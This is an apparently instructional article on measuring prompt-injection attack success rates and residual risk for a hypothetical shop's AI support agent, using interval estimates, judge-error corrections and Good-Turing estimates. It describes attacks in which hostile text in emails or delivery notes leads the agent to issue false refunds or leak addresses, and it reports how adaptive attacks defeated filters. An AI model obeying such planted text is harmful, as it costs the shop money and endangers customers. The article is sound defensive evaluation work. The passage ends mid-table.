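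( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 0.02 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. If assessors repeated the assessment many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 0.1% to 3.9%, which makes the agent look safer. With one success in 200, its lower end would be negative, which is impossible for a rate.

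Roughly halving the width of the interval means writing four times as many cases. If the assessors wrote 800 cases and 16 attacks succeeded, the ASR would still be 2% and the interval would be 1.2% to 3.2%.

Assessors can save effort by writing only 10 cases and trying each 20 times, which also gives 200 attempts. Suppose four attempts succeed, all in the same case. The per-attempt ASR is again 2%, but the Wilson interval above no longer applies. It treats the 200 results as independent, whereas one success at a case is evidence that other attempts at that case will succeed too. The assessors have learned a good deal, but only about these ten situations. The ASR per case within 20 attempts is 1/10, with a Wilson interval from 1.8% to 40%.

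The effective sample size puts a number on the loss. For *n* cases with *k* attempts each, it is

*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between cases. If one of the ten cases has a true success rate of 20% and the others are at zero, *ρ* is about 0.18, and the 200 attempts carry as much information about the average rate as 45 separate cases. Even thousands of attempts at each would never raise that above about 54.

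Repeated attempts are still useful because they can reveal an attack that works one time in ten, but assessors have to report the number of cases and the number of attempts separately.

### A fixed test set and the wider population

The shop might use the baseline to learn how its agent does on these 200 cases, or how it would do on all the similar cases that somebody could have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) makes this distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential similar items "generalized accuracy".

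The estimates may be almost identical while the uncertainty differs. If the shop cares only about its own 200 cases, the only uncertainty comes from the agent behaving differently from run to run, and the assessors can make that as small as they like by repeating each case. If the shop cares about similar cases in general, the choice of these 200 adds uncertainty that repetition can't remove. The interval of 0.8% to 5.0% is for this wider question and assumes the 200 cases resemble a random sample.

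Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, gives wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for accuracy on the fixed questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Similarly, one version of the shop's filter might be reliably better than another on the 200 test emails, but the shop could not conclude from this that it is better against email attacks in general.

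Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each question is as well as how good each AI model is. These can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. They also separate variation between runs of the same question from variation between questions. For example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about data tables and one about logical arguments. Results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question, but more from question to question, than results on the logic problems.

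The idea that test cases are a sample from a wider population fits security testing less well than ordinary benchmarks, because attackers search for an email that works rather than drawing one at random from a pool of similar ones. A confidence interval on the baseline doesn't account for that search.

### When the judge is wrong

So far, we have assumed that every recorded success is real. This is nearly true for refunds, because the payment log shows whether money moved. Other outcomes need interpretation. For example, a program that searches replies for addresses will miss a phrase like "above the bakery by the station" that reveals where the other customer lives, so the shop may use a language model to judge the replies instead.

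Such a judge misses some successful attacks and wrongly flags some failed ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of successful attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks it flags. Suppose the shop's judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Nearly all the attacks failed, so 1% of the failures is about two cases, and around half of the four flagged cases would be false alarms.

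The observed rate is a mixture of correct and false flags:

observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes among its methods under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

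For the shop, this is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. The formula assumes that the judge is better than guessing, meaning that its true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the shop's judge, false flags and missed successes cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. A fairly secure agent with a rate below that looks worse than it is, because false flags outnumber missed successes, while a weak agent with a rate above it looks better than it is.

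The shop also has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a separate set of results. Suppose they identify 50 successful attacks, of which the judge flagged 45, and 200 failed attacks, of which it flagged two. Lee and colleagues give a method for calculating an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the attack results and these labels. Here the interval runs from 0% to about 4.9%. The corrected rate of 1.1% is a better estimate than the uncorrected 2%, but the shop can't rule out a true rate of zero or one close to 5%.

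*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for judge errors becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge flags successful attacks at only a slightly higher rate than failed ones. The shop should then get a better judge or have people read the replies.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, an agent that resists every attack will still appear to fail in 22% of cases after 25 attempts, and in 63% after 100.

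*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests. The attacks and the choice of target model changed the style of the answers so much that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. Answers wrongly marked as harmful disproportionately inflated the success rate of one attack, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the study measures false successes much better than missed ones. It also concerns text, where harm is a matter of opinion. A judge that reads a payment log should be far more accurate.

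A judge can also miss nearly every fault. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) looked for ordinary faults, rather than attacks, in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic pass-or-fail check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The language model that served as judge had flagged many such problems in its comments, which mentioned a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of 114 comments about orders and confirmations ended up under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on these scores.

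No correction can fix a result like that, because a check that never flags such a defect has true-positive and false-positive rates of zero, and the formula then divides zero by zero. Before relying on an automated judge, the shop should give it a few known successes, such as attempt 7 of PA-16, and confirm that they appear in the final count.

### When two rates can be compared

People often want an ASR so they can compare it with another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Each ASR, they say, is an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and the conditions they work under, including how many attempts they get.

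They give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR be a sound measurement of its own probability. A larger sample can't fix a comparison that fails the first condition. For example, adding patients to a study wouldn't justify comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

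Jailbreaks are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One team reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and an established method 31%. For the new method, the team generated 392 answers to each request, picked the most promising one and checked whether it was harmful. For the older method, it generated one answer to each request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

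Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak methods clearly needed to be compared with a tougher baseline.

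A comparison between two systems can be invalid even when the same judge scores both. In another of their examples, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each system. On one system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, which gives an ASR of 46%. On the other, those rates are 90% and 30%, which gives an ASR of 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. They therefore want evaluators to report a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

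The definition of success can have just as large an effect. When Dingeto and Leeney tested GPT-5.4-mini on scenarios where attacks were known to work, the ASR was 85.7% if they counted partial successes and 61.7% if they did not. The ASR also depends on how failed test runs are counted. Against Sonnet, 14 of the 215 scenarios never ran because the attacking model didn't produce a usable attack. Dingeto and Leeney say in one place that they excluded such runs and in another that they counted them as failures. Sonnet's ASR of 32.1% matches 69 successes in 215 scenarios, with the 14 counted as failures. Excluding the 14 would raise it to 34.3%.

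Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely depending on how they are measured. In the benchmark that The Decoder reported, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 0.5% in a public competition that Gray Swan ran. The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. It also included all of the more than 272,000 attempts by 464 participants of varying skill, whereas the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong. The roughly ninefold difference is therefore not evidence that the model became safer.

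The figures that developers publish are also hard for buyers to compare. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and for 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google published no injection results. A buyer choosing a model can't rank the three from these figures and would have to run its own test cases on each.

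Few published comparisons would fully meet the strict conditions set by Chouldechova and colleagues. A company can more easily compare two settings of its own agent. If the shop runs the same 200 cases, the same number of times, with two versions of its filter, and judges success from the payment log and outbox, it avoids most of the problems above. Comparing one risk with another is still difficult. If forged refunds succeed in 3% of cases and address leaks in 1%, the agent may be better at protecting addresses, or the team may have written weaker attacks on them.

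### What belongs beside the rate

An ASR counts every success equally. In CAISI's five tasks, the harmless email to a stranger counted as much as the theft and ransom of the user's files. CAISI found that the file theft rarely succeeded but argued that it still deserved attention because the harm would be so great. The malicious script was worse because it often succeeded and could enable further attacks. The Princeton University researchers similarly argue that a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one with frequent, harmless failures. They want reliability reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity.

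The shop's baseline should therefore list the four successful attacks by type, because four false refunds would give the same 2% ASR as three false refunds and one leaked address.

The ASR also ignores the work the agent is there to do, so the assessors need honest requests alongside the attacks. Suppose they run 200 of each on three versions of the agent:

| Measure | Current agent | Agent with a stricter filter | Agent that refuses everything |
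|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Honest requests handled correctly | 190 of 200 (95%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Honest requests wrongly blocked | 2 of 200 (1%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The useless agent ranks best if ASR is the only measure. The stricter filter presents a more realistic dilemma. It appears to stop three more attacks, a difference small enough to be chance, and it blocks 22 more honest customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks would have done and whether an employee can quickly answer the blocked emails.

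Some benchmarks combine security and usefulness in one score. Dingeto and Leeney's joint measure gives credit only if the attack fails and the agent completes the legitimate task, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. But a single score can hide whether the agent failed on security or on the task, so the shop would do better to report both results separately.

False alarms need to be reported separately because even a small percentage can affect many people. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the software company StackOne, also built a filter that scans text before the agent reads it. The filter cut attack success on three models from between 86% and 88% to about 11%. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless texts, but with so few texts, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. At a shop that receives 1,000 honest customer emails a day, the filter could wrongly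 block up to 27 of them.

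## Residual risk when tests find little or nothing

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that the assessors ran, but an agent's residual risk includes every attack that could still get past its defences. To define it exactly, an assessor picks one type of harm, such as false refunds, and one period, such as a year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate a risk by multiplying how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. Residual risk is the same product with the defences in place, added up over every kind of attack *i*:

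*R* = Σ *Nᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *Lᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in the year, *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds against the defended agent, and *L* is the loss from one success.

The assessors know much more about some terms in this sum than about others:

- **Known weaknesses left in place.** The tests found these, so there is an estimate of *p*. If the shop postpones repairing the delivery-note leak, it does so knowing that the attack worked in 2 of 20 attempts.
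- **Weaknesses too rare for the tests to show.** The assessors tried this kind of attack and it failed every time, but *p* may still be above zero.
- **Attacks nobody tried.** Here *p* could be anything. This group includes new tricks, untested entry points and risks that somebody wrongly marked "not applicable".

Repeating the same kind of attempt helps only with finding rare weaknesses. Addressing untried attacks requires different tests, or limits that hold whatever the attacker does.

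### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the assessors make 300 independent attempts to obtain a false refund, and all of them fail. The true success rate *p* might be zero, but it might also be half a percent. The highest plausible value follows in a few steps:

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*.
2. All 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.
3. This probability shrinks as *p* grows. Set it to 5%, so that (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.
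4. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

This is the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find nothing. For a large number of attempts *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*.

Even a limit of 1% can leave a substantial risk if an attacker keeps trying. The last column below shows the chance of at least one success in 100 tries if the true rate is at the limit.

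| Clean attempts | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

To show with the same 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is below 5%, the assessors need about 58 × *k* attempts with no successes. If the attacker can send 100 emails, they need more than 5,800. The shop could run that many attempts automatically but would struggle to write enough different emails.

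As with the baseline, the 1% limit applies to other emails of the same kind only if each of the 300 attempts used a different email. If the assessors had sent 15 emails 20 times each, the limit would be 18%.

Even with 300 different emails, a true rate of 1% could mean that every email works one time in a hundred, or that one email in a hundred works every time. An attacker who varied the wording would have the same 63% chance in both cases, but in the second case they could reuse the successful email on every later order, or sell it.

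The limit also depends on the judge. Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that a statistical guarantee covers only the faults that the checking program can recognise. If the shop's judge catches 90% of successful attacks, the limit rises from 1% to 1.1%, and if it catches only 20%, the limit rises to 5%.

### Estimating what the tests have not yet found

The zero-success limit does not distinguish between kinds of success. When tests find a few successes, assessors can also count the techniques that worked only once. If every success repeats a technique already seen, the testers have probably found most of what their method can find, but if nearly every success uses a new technique, there are probably many more to find.

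Ecologists surveying rainforest insects have a similar problem, because they can never catch every species. *STADS* (Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species; Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software and looks for faults. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the software's behavior on that input corresponds to the insect's species.

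The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also carries Alan Turing's name. It estimates the probability that the next attempt will produce a kind of result that nobody has seen so far:

*U* = *f₁* / *n*

where *f₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of attempts.

This works because, if the attempts are independent draws from a fixed source, any of the *n* attempts could equally well have come last. An attempt that came last would have produced something new exactly when its kind of result appears once in the whole set. This is true for a share *f₁*/*n* of the attempts, so that share estimates the chance that a new attempt produces something new.

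Suppose the assessors make 500 attempts against the support agent and 11 succeed:

| Kind of success | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Forged approval from management | 4 |
| Forged change to the refund policy | 2 |
| Five other kinds | 1 each |

The attack success rate is 11/500, so the next attempt has roughly a 2.2% chance of success. Nearly half of that chance, 5/500 or 1% by the Good-Turing estimate, comes from methods the assessors haven't yet seen.

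Böhme also gives formulas for what further testing would achieve. The number of kinds still unseen is roughly *f₁*²/(2*f₂*), where *f₂* is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Here that is 25/2, or about 12. Another 500 attempts would lower the chance of a new kind only from 1% to about 0.7%. The shop might reasonably spend the money on restricting the agent's tools instead.

If no attack succeeds, *f₁* is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Böhme solves this by counting kinds of behaviour as well as faults. The assessors could sort their 300 clean attempts by the sequence of tools the agent used. Suppose 270 attempts follow one sequence, 24 follow another, and six each follow a sequence that appears only once. The estimated chance of new behaviour on the next attempt is then 6/300, or 2%. A false refund would also count as new behaviour, so its chance should be no higher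 than that. The zero-success limit of 1% is tighter in this example, but the six one-off sequences are still worth reading because they show where the agent did something unusual.

### How far to trust the estimate

Small counts make the estimate unstable. Five one-off successes could easily have been two or eight, which would give 0.4% or 1.6%. A mathematical guarantee exists, but it is very loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes it in this form: with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error is no larger than

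1/*n* + 2.42 √( ln(4/*γ*) / *n* )

For 500 attempts and 95% confidence, the formula allows an error of up to 23 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error below one point would take about 257,000 attempts. The formula has to hold for the worst possible mixture of kinds, so the typical error is much smaller, but an assessor shouldn't present the 1% as a proven limit. The paper adapts the estimate to language models that may decline to answer, as part of a theory of why they state falsehoods, and does not involve attackers.

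The result also depends on how the assessors define a kind. If they sorted the five one-off successes into two broader kinds, one with three successes and one with two, no kind would have appeared exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero. They should write down their definitions before they see the results.

A larger problem is that real attackers don't choose from the same set of attacks as the testers. As Böhme explains, the estimate applies only to an attacker with similar or weaker tools. He gives the example of an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery runs low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it, however long it runs, and its results can't be used to estimate the flaw's probability. Likewise, if all 500 attempts on the support agent arrived by email, the 1% figure doesn't cover attacks in delivery notes. Even within email, an attack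 that makes up one in 10,000 of the testers' messages might make up half of a criminal's, because the criminal has read about it on a forum.

Testers that learn as they go cause another error in the estimates. An adaptive fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier promising ones, and its chance of finding a particular fault rises as it learns, while the formula assumes a constant chance. In his original study, Böhme ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates held up reasonably well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk under adaptive testing. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

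Good-Turing can also overstate the risk. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found that this happens when testers count pieces of code reached, because one input can reach many new pieces at once and each counts as a separate discovery. A tester relying on the usual estimate would test seven times longer before stopping than one using the paper's corrected version. All three studies concern ordinary software, so they don't show how large either error would be for attacks on language models. But a red team that revises its emails after each failure works much like an adaptive fuzzer, so its estimate is more likely to be too low.

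One way around this is to count whole searches instead of single attempts. Suppose 20 testers work separately for a day each, revising their attacks as they like, and none obtains a false refund. The upper limit on the chance that another tester of similar skill would succeed in a day is then 14%. With only two testers, the limit would be 78%.

### What happens when attackers search harder

The Gray Swan competition that included Opus 4.5 shows how much a small test could miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants competed for a share of $40,000 by planting hostile text in the data that agents read. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

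After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, but the pattern still matters to assessors because, if every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, a test of 300 attempts would record no successes 22% of the time. Although few attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

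Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues regard the success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The participants' access to this information supports that view, but the rates are averages, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert working alone could well do better.

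The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may inflate the transfer rates, and 44 attacks is a small sample. Still, an assessor who borrows a test set should find out which model the attacks originally defeated, because a strong model's resistance to attacks collected from a weak one is little evidence that it is secure.

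Attackers can also tailor their search to a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The automated attacks repeatedly generated hostile texts, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist injection, 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones. In CAISI's tests, tailored attacks similarly raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

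Four of the defences were filters like the one that scans the shop's email. Three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The attacking program could use the filter's confidence score after each try, which a customer would not see. But if the shop uses a commercial filter, an attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

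Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets one program against hundreds of people, and automated attackers have probably improved since. Still, the result suggests that an assessment using only one method of attack will miss some weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust. At best, it can show that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

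A report therefore has to describe how serious the attempt was. For example, Gray Swan tested the Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker, on 85 recorded agent tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discloses that Shade was trained against Claude models and warns readers to be careful about comparing models. An attacker trained against one family of models may be weaker against another, so a low attack success rate could partly reflect that mismatch.

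### Automated attackers that repeat themselves

Automated attackers can easily run thousands of attempts, but those attempts may be much alike. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another, rewarding it only for success. At intervals during training, Tava measured how much the attacks for the same harmful request varied, compared with those of the untrained attacker. A score of 1 means no variety was lost, and 0.75 means a quarter was lost.

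After 12 rounds, three separate runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Judged by success rate alone, the attacker had greatly improved, because the first attack now worked for between 58% and 85% of requests, up from 4% or less.

The loss of variety took time to appear. None of the six checks at rounds 4 and 8 met Tava's criterion for a reduction, and one run scored 1.08 at round 4, which means it was slightly more varied than at the start. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) then compared three training set-ups, running each once. The table shows the scores halfway through and at the end.

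| Set-up | Variety after 12 updates | Variety after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Only the attacker learns | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both learn, with the attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.71 |

After 12 updates, the slow learner's attacks were still varied, but only 16% of them worked, compared with 50% and 61% for the other two. It may not have learned enough by then to start repeating itself. By the end, the attacks from all three had become less varied.

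The measure compares the wording and meaning of texts, so it doesn't count strategies directly. Attacks also grew longer during training, which explains part of the fall. Both studies used small models and requests for harmful text, with no agents or tools. A single run per set-up also can't separate the effect of the set-up from chance.

If attackers of agents behave similarly, though, the Good-Turing estimate could be misleadingly low. An attacker that stops exploring and repeats the same attack produces few one-off successes, so the estimate falls towards zero even though as many weaknesses remain as before. The shop's assessors could guard against this by restarting the automated attacker several times, saving attacks from early in its training, and having people try approaches it has abandoned.

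### A written statement for one risk

The assessors now have to turn all this into something the shop can act on. Suppose the shop has repaired the weaknesses its baseline revealed, and the assessors have tested again for false refunds. Their statement might read:

> This statement covers false refunds, which are refunds the shop does not owe but the support agent issues because of hostile text in an email or delivery note. The assessors ran 300 different cases once each, 180 by email and 120 by delivery note, and none produced a false refund. The 95% upper confidence limit on the false refund rate is 1.0% overall, 1.7% for email and 2.5% for delivery notes. Two outside testers then spent five days each revising attacks against a copy of the agent with its filter on, and neither succeeded. The payment software limits each refund to 100 dollars and each order to one refund, but nothing limits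 the total per day. If the shop received 1,000 hostile messages a year like those tested, the expected loss would be at most about 1,000 dollars. If somebody found a reliable method and shared it, 400 false refunds would cost up to 40,000 dollars. The filter does not scan delivery notes, and nobody tested attacks in languages other than English, attacks that combine an email with a delivery note, or notes more than a week old. The shop's finance director accepts this risk until 1 March 2027 or until the model, tools or filter change, whichever comes first.

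The words "like those tested" limit the 1% to the assessors' own cases. The 40,000-dollar figure shows what could happen if an attacker does better than the assessors did. That figure rests on a guess about how many refunds would go out before anybody noticed. The statement should name whoever made the guess, and the shop can replace the guess once it knows how quickly its staff spot unusual refunds.

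The two outside testers' work is reported as ten days of skilled effort, without a success rate. Two failed searches are compatible with a success rate of 78%, as shown above, so a percentage would not be informative. The effort is still useful to report because readers can compare it with what a criminal might put in to steal refunds of 100 dollars each.

The finance director signs because the shop bears the loss and can decide to pay for more protection. The end date is the day the shop plans to let the agent keep summaries of past conversations, because the decision would then need to be reconsidered.

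A statement about leaked addresses would need the same parts but could not rely on a cap. Its loss section would have to describe what could happen to the people whose addresses leaked, and the shop would be accepting a risk that falls mainly on its customers.

### Whether a single score is justified

Managers often want a single number for residual risk, and there are good reasons to give them one. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no acceptable level of residual risk, so individual researchers relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop. A numerical threshold would at least have made their decisions comparable.

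Murray and colleagues add that people can notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, somebody can correct the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check. Another approach is to state a loss that an organisation would exceed only with a small, specified probability. *Calculating residual cyber-risk* (University of Oxford and AXIS, 2020) recommends such a measure, cyber value at risk, for deciding whether security spending is adequate.

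A score can look just as precise when it rests on guesses as when it rests on data. Murray and colleagues therefore give each quantity a most likely value and a range, then simulate many combinations of values to produce a range for the total. They acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI systems to check the results against.

The shop can do a simple version by hand. If it expects 200 to 5,000 hostile messages a year, a success rate of 0% to 1%, and a loss of 20 to 100 dollars per success, the expected yearly loss is between 0 and 5,000 dollars. A single score of 500 dollars would fall inside that range but would not show how wide it is. The range covers only attacks like those the assessors tried. The success rate for untried attacks would be a guess, and combining it with measured figures would make the total harder to interpret.

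Combining different harms in one score is worse. A shop that counts refunds and leaked addresses in the same total has to assign a monetary value to each leaked address, and that value should be much higher for a customer hiding from a violent former partner. Two agents could get the same score even though one occasionally loses money and the other occasionally endangers someone.

It is therefore reasonable to give a dollar range for false refunds from tested attacks, as long as the assumptions appear beside it. The range can help the shop decide whether a better filter is worth its price. An overall score for the agent would be unjustified because it would mix measurements with guesses and money with personal safety.

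For losses from untried attacks, a limit gives the shop a more dependable number than an estimate does. Suppose the shop sets the payment software to stop the agent's refunds at 1,000 dollars a day, and an employee checks the refund log every week. False refunds could then cost at most 7,000 dollars between checks, even if the attacker used a method nobody had imagined. However, honest customers would wait for their money on a busy day, and the shop would need to test that the payment software enforces the limit.

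## Repeating tests to see whether defences have weakened

The finance director accepted the risk of false refunds only until the model, tools or filter change. When one of them does, the shop has to test again. The attack success rate may have risen because the agent has become worse at resisting the same attacks, in which case the shop should find the change responsible and undo or repair it. It may also have risen because attackers have become better at fooling the same agent. Undoing the last update won't help then, and the shop needs a stronger defence.

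### Fixed cases and fresh attacks

To see whether the agent has become worse, assessors need to rerun the baseline cases as a fixed set, with the same attack texts, starting data, number of attempts and judge. They also need testers to develop new adaptive attacks against the current agent, to see whether attackers have become better. The effort spent on these attacks has to stay the same from round to round, for example two outside testers for five days each with the same information. A team that searches for twice as long will usually find more, even if nothing else has changed.

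Repeating only a fixed set of attacks can give false reassurance. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful requests, to screen inputs to the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attack texts prepared in advance succeeded 8.2% of the time, while two automated attackers that revised their texts after each failure succeeded 39.9% and 97.9% of the time. A company that repeated only the prepared texts every month would have kept getting about 8%. These attacks tried to obtain harmful text rather than redirect an agent, but Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for prompt injection.

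Fixed sets of attacks also become less useful over time. Le and colleagues left two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of one comparison because the prepared attacks hardly ever worked on them, even with no defence. The adaptive attackers still succeeded against these models 16% to 30% of the time. A set with a success rate near zero can reveal a serious decline in security, but it can't show which of two defences is better.

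Testing only with new attacks leaves other gaps. Testers may not retry an old attack, so a weakness that the shop repaired in spring could return unnoticed. If more attacks succeed, testers also can't tell whether the defences weakened or the attacks improved. The Hacker News (2026) described a test of GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini send out sensitive data in 10 tasks. It succeeded in more cases than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had simply instructed to attack. Both faced the same agent, so a security team that had switched attackers between rounds could easily have concluded that the agent had weakened.

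If the shop can still run the old agent, it can separate the two effects by testing both agents with both kinds of attack.

| | Attacks from the baseline | Fresh attacks at the same effort |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | The baseline result | How much attackers have improved |
| Current agent | How much the agent has weakened | How the agent does against today's attackers |

Tests with fresh attacks give noisy results because each tester's whole search for a working attack counts as one result, so there are few results to compare. If 2 of 20 testers obtained a false refund within a day last spring and 6 of 20 do so now, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24).

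A new attack that succeeds should be added to the fixed test set, as described in *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial by Giskard, which sells testing software. But engineers who have seen an attack may fix the agent only against that exact wording, so they should not see every test case.

### From 4 successes to 10

The shop's baseline was 4 successful attacks in 200 cases. Suppose the shop makes no repairs, and three months later the assessors run the same 200 cases once each. This time 10 attacks succeed, so the attack success rate has risen from 2% to 5%.

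One way to test this difference is to treat the rounds as two separate samples. The average rate *p̄* is 14/400, or 3.5%, and the test statistic is:

*z* = (0.05 − 0.02) / √( 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / 200 ) = 1.63

This gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in ten. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with such small counts, gives about 0.17.

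But this calculation doesn't account for the assessors running the same cases twice. McNemar's test does, by comparing each case with itself and counting only the cases whose result changed. If the agent is the same as before, a case that changed is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. With *b* new successes and *c* new blocks, where *b* is the larger number, the p-value is twice the chance of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses.

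Two different sets of results could lie behind the rise from 4 to 10:

| Worked both times | New successes | New blocks | Failed both times | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 190 | 0.03 |
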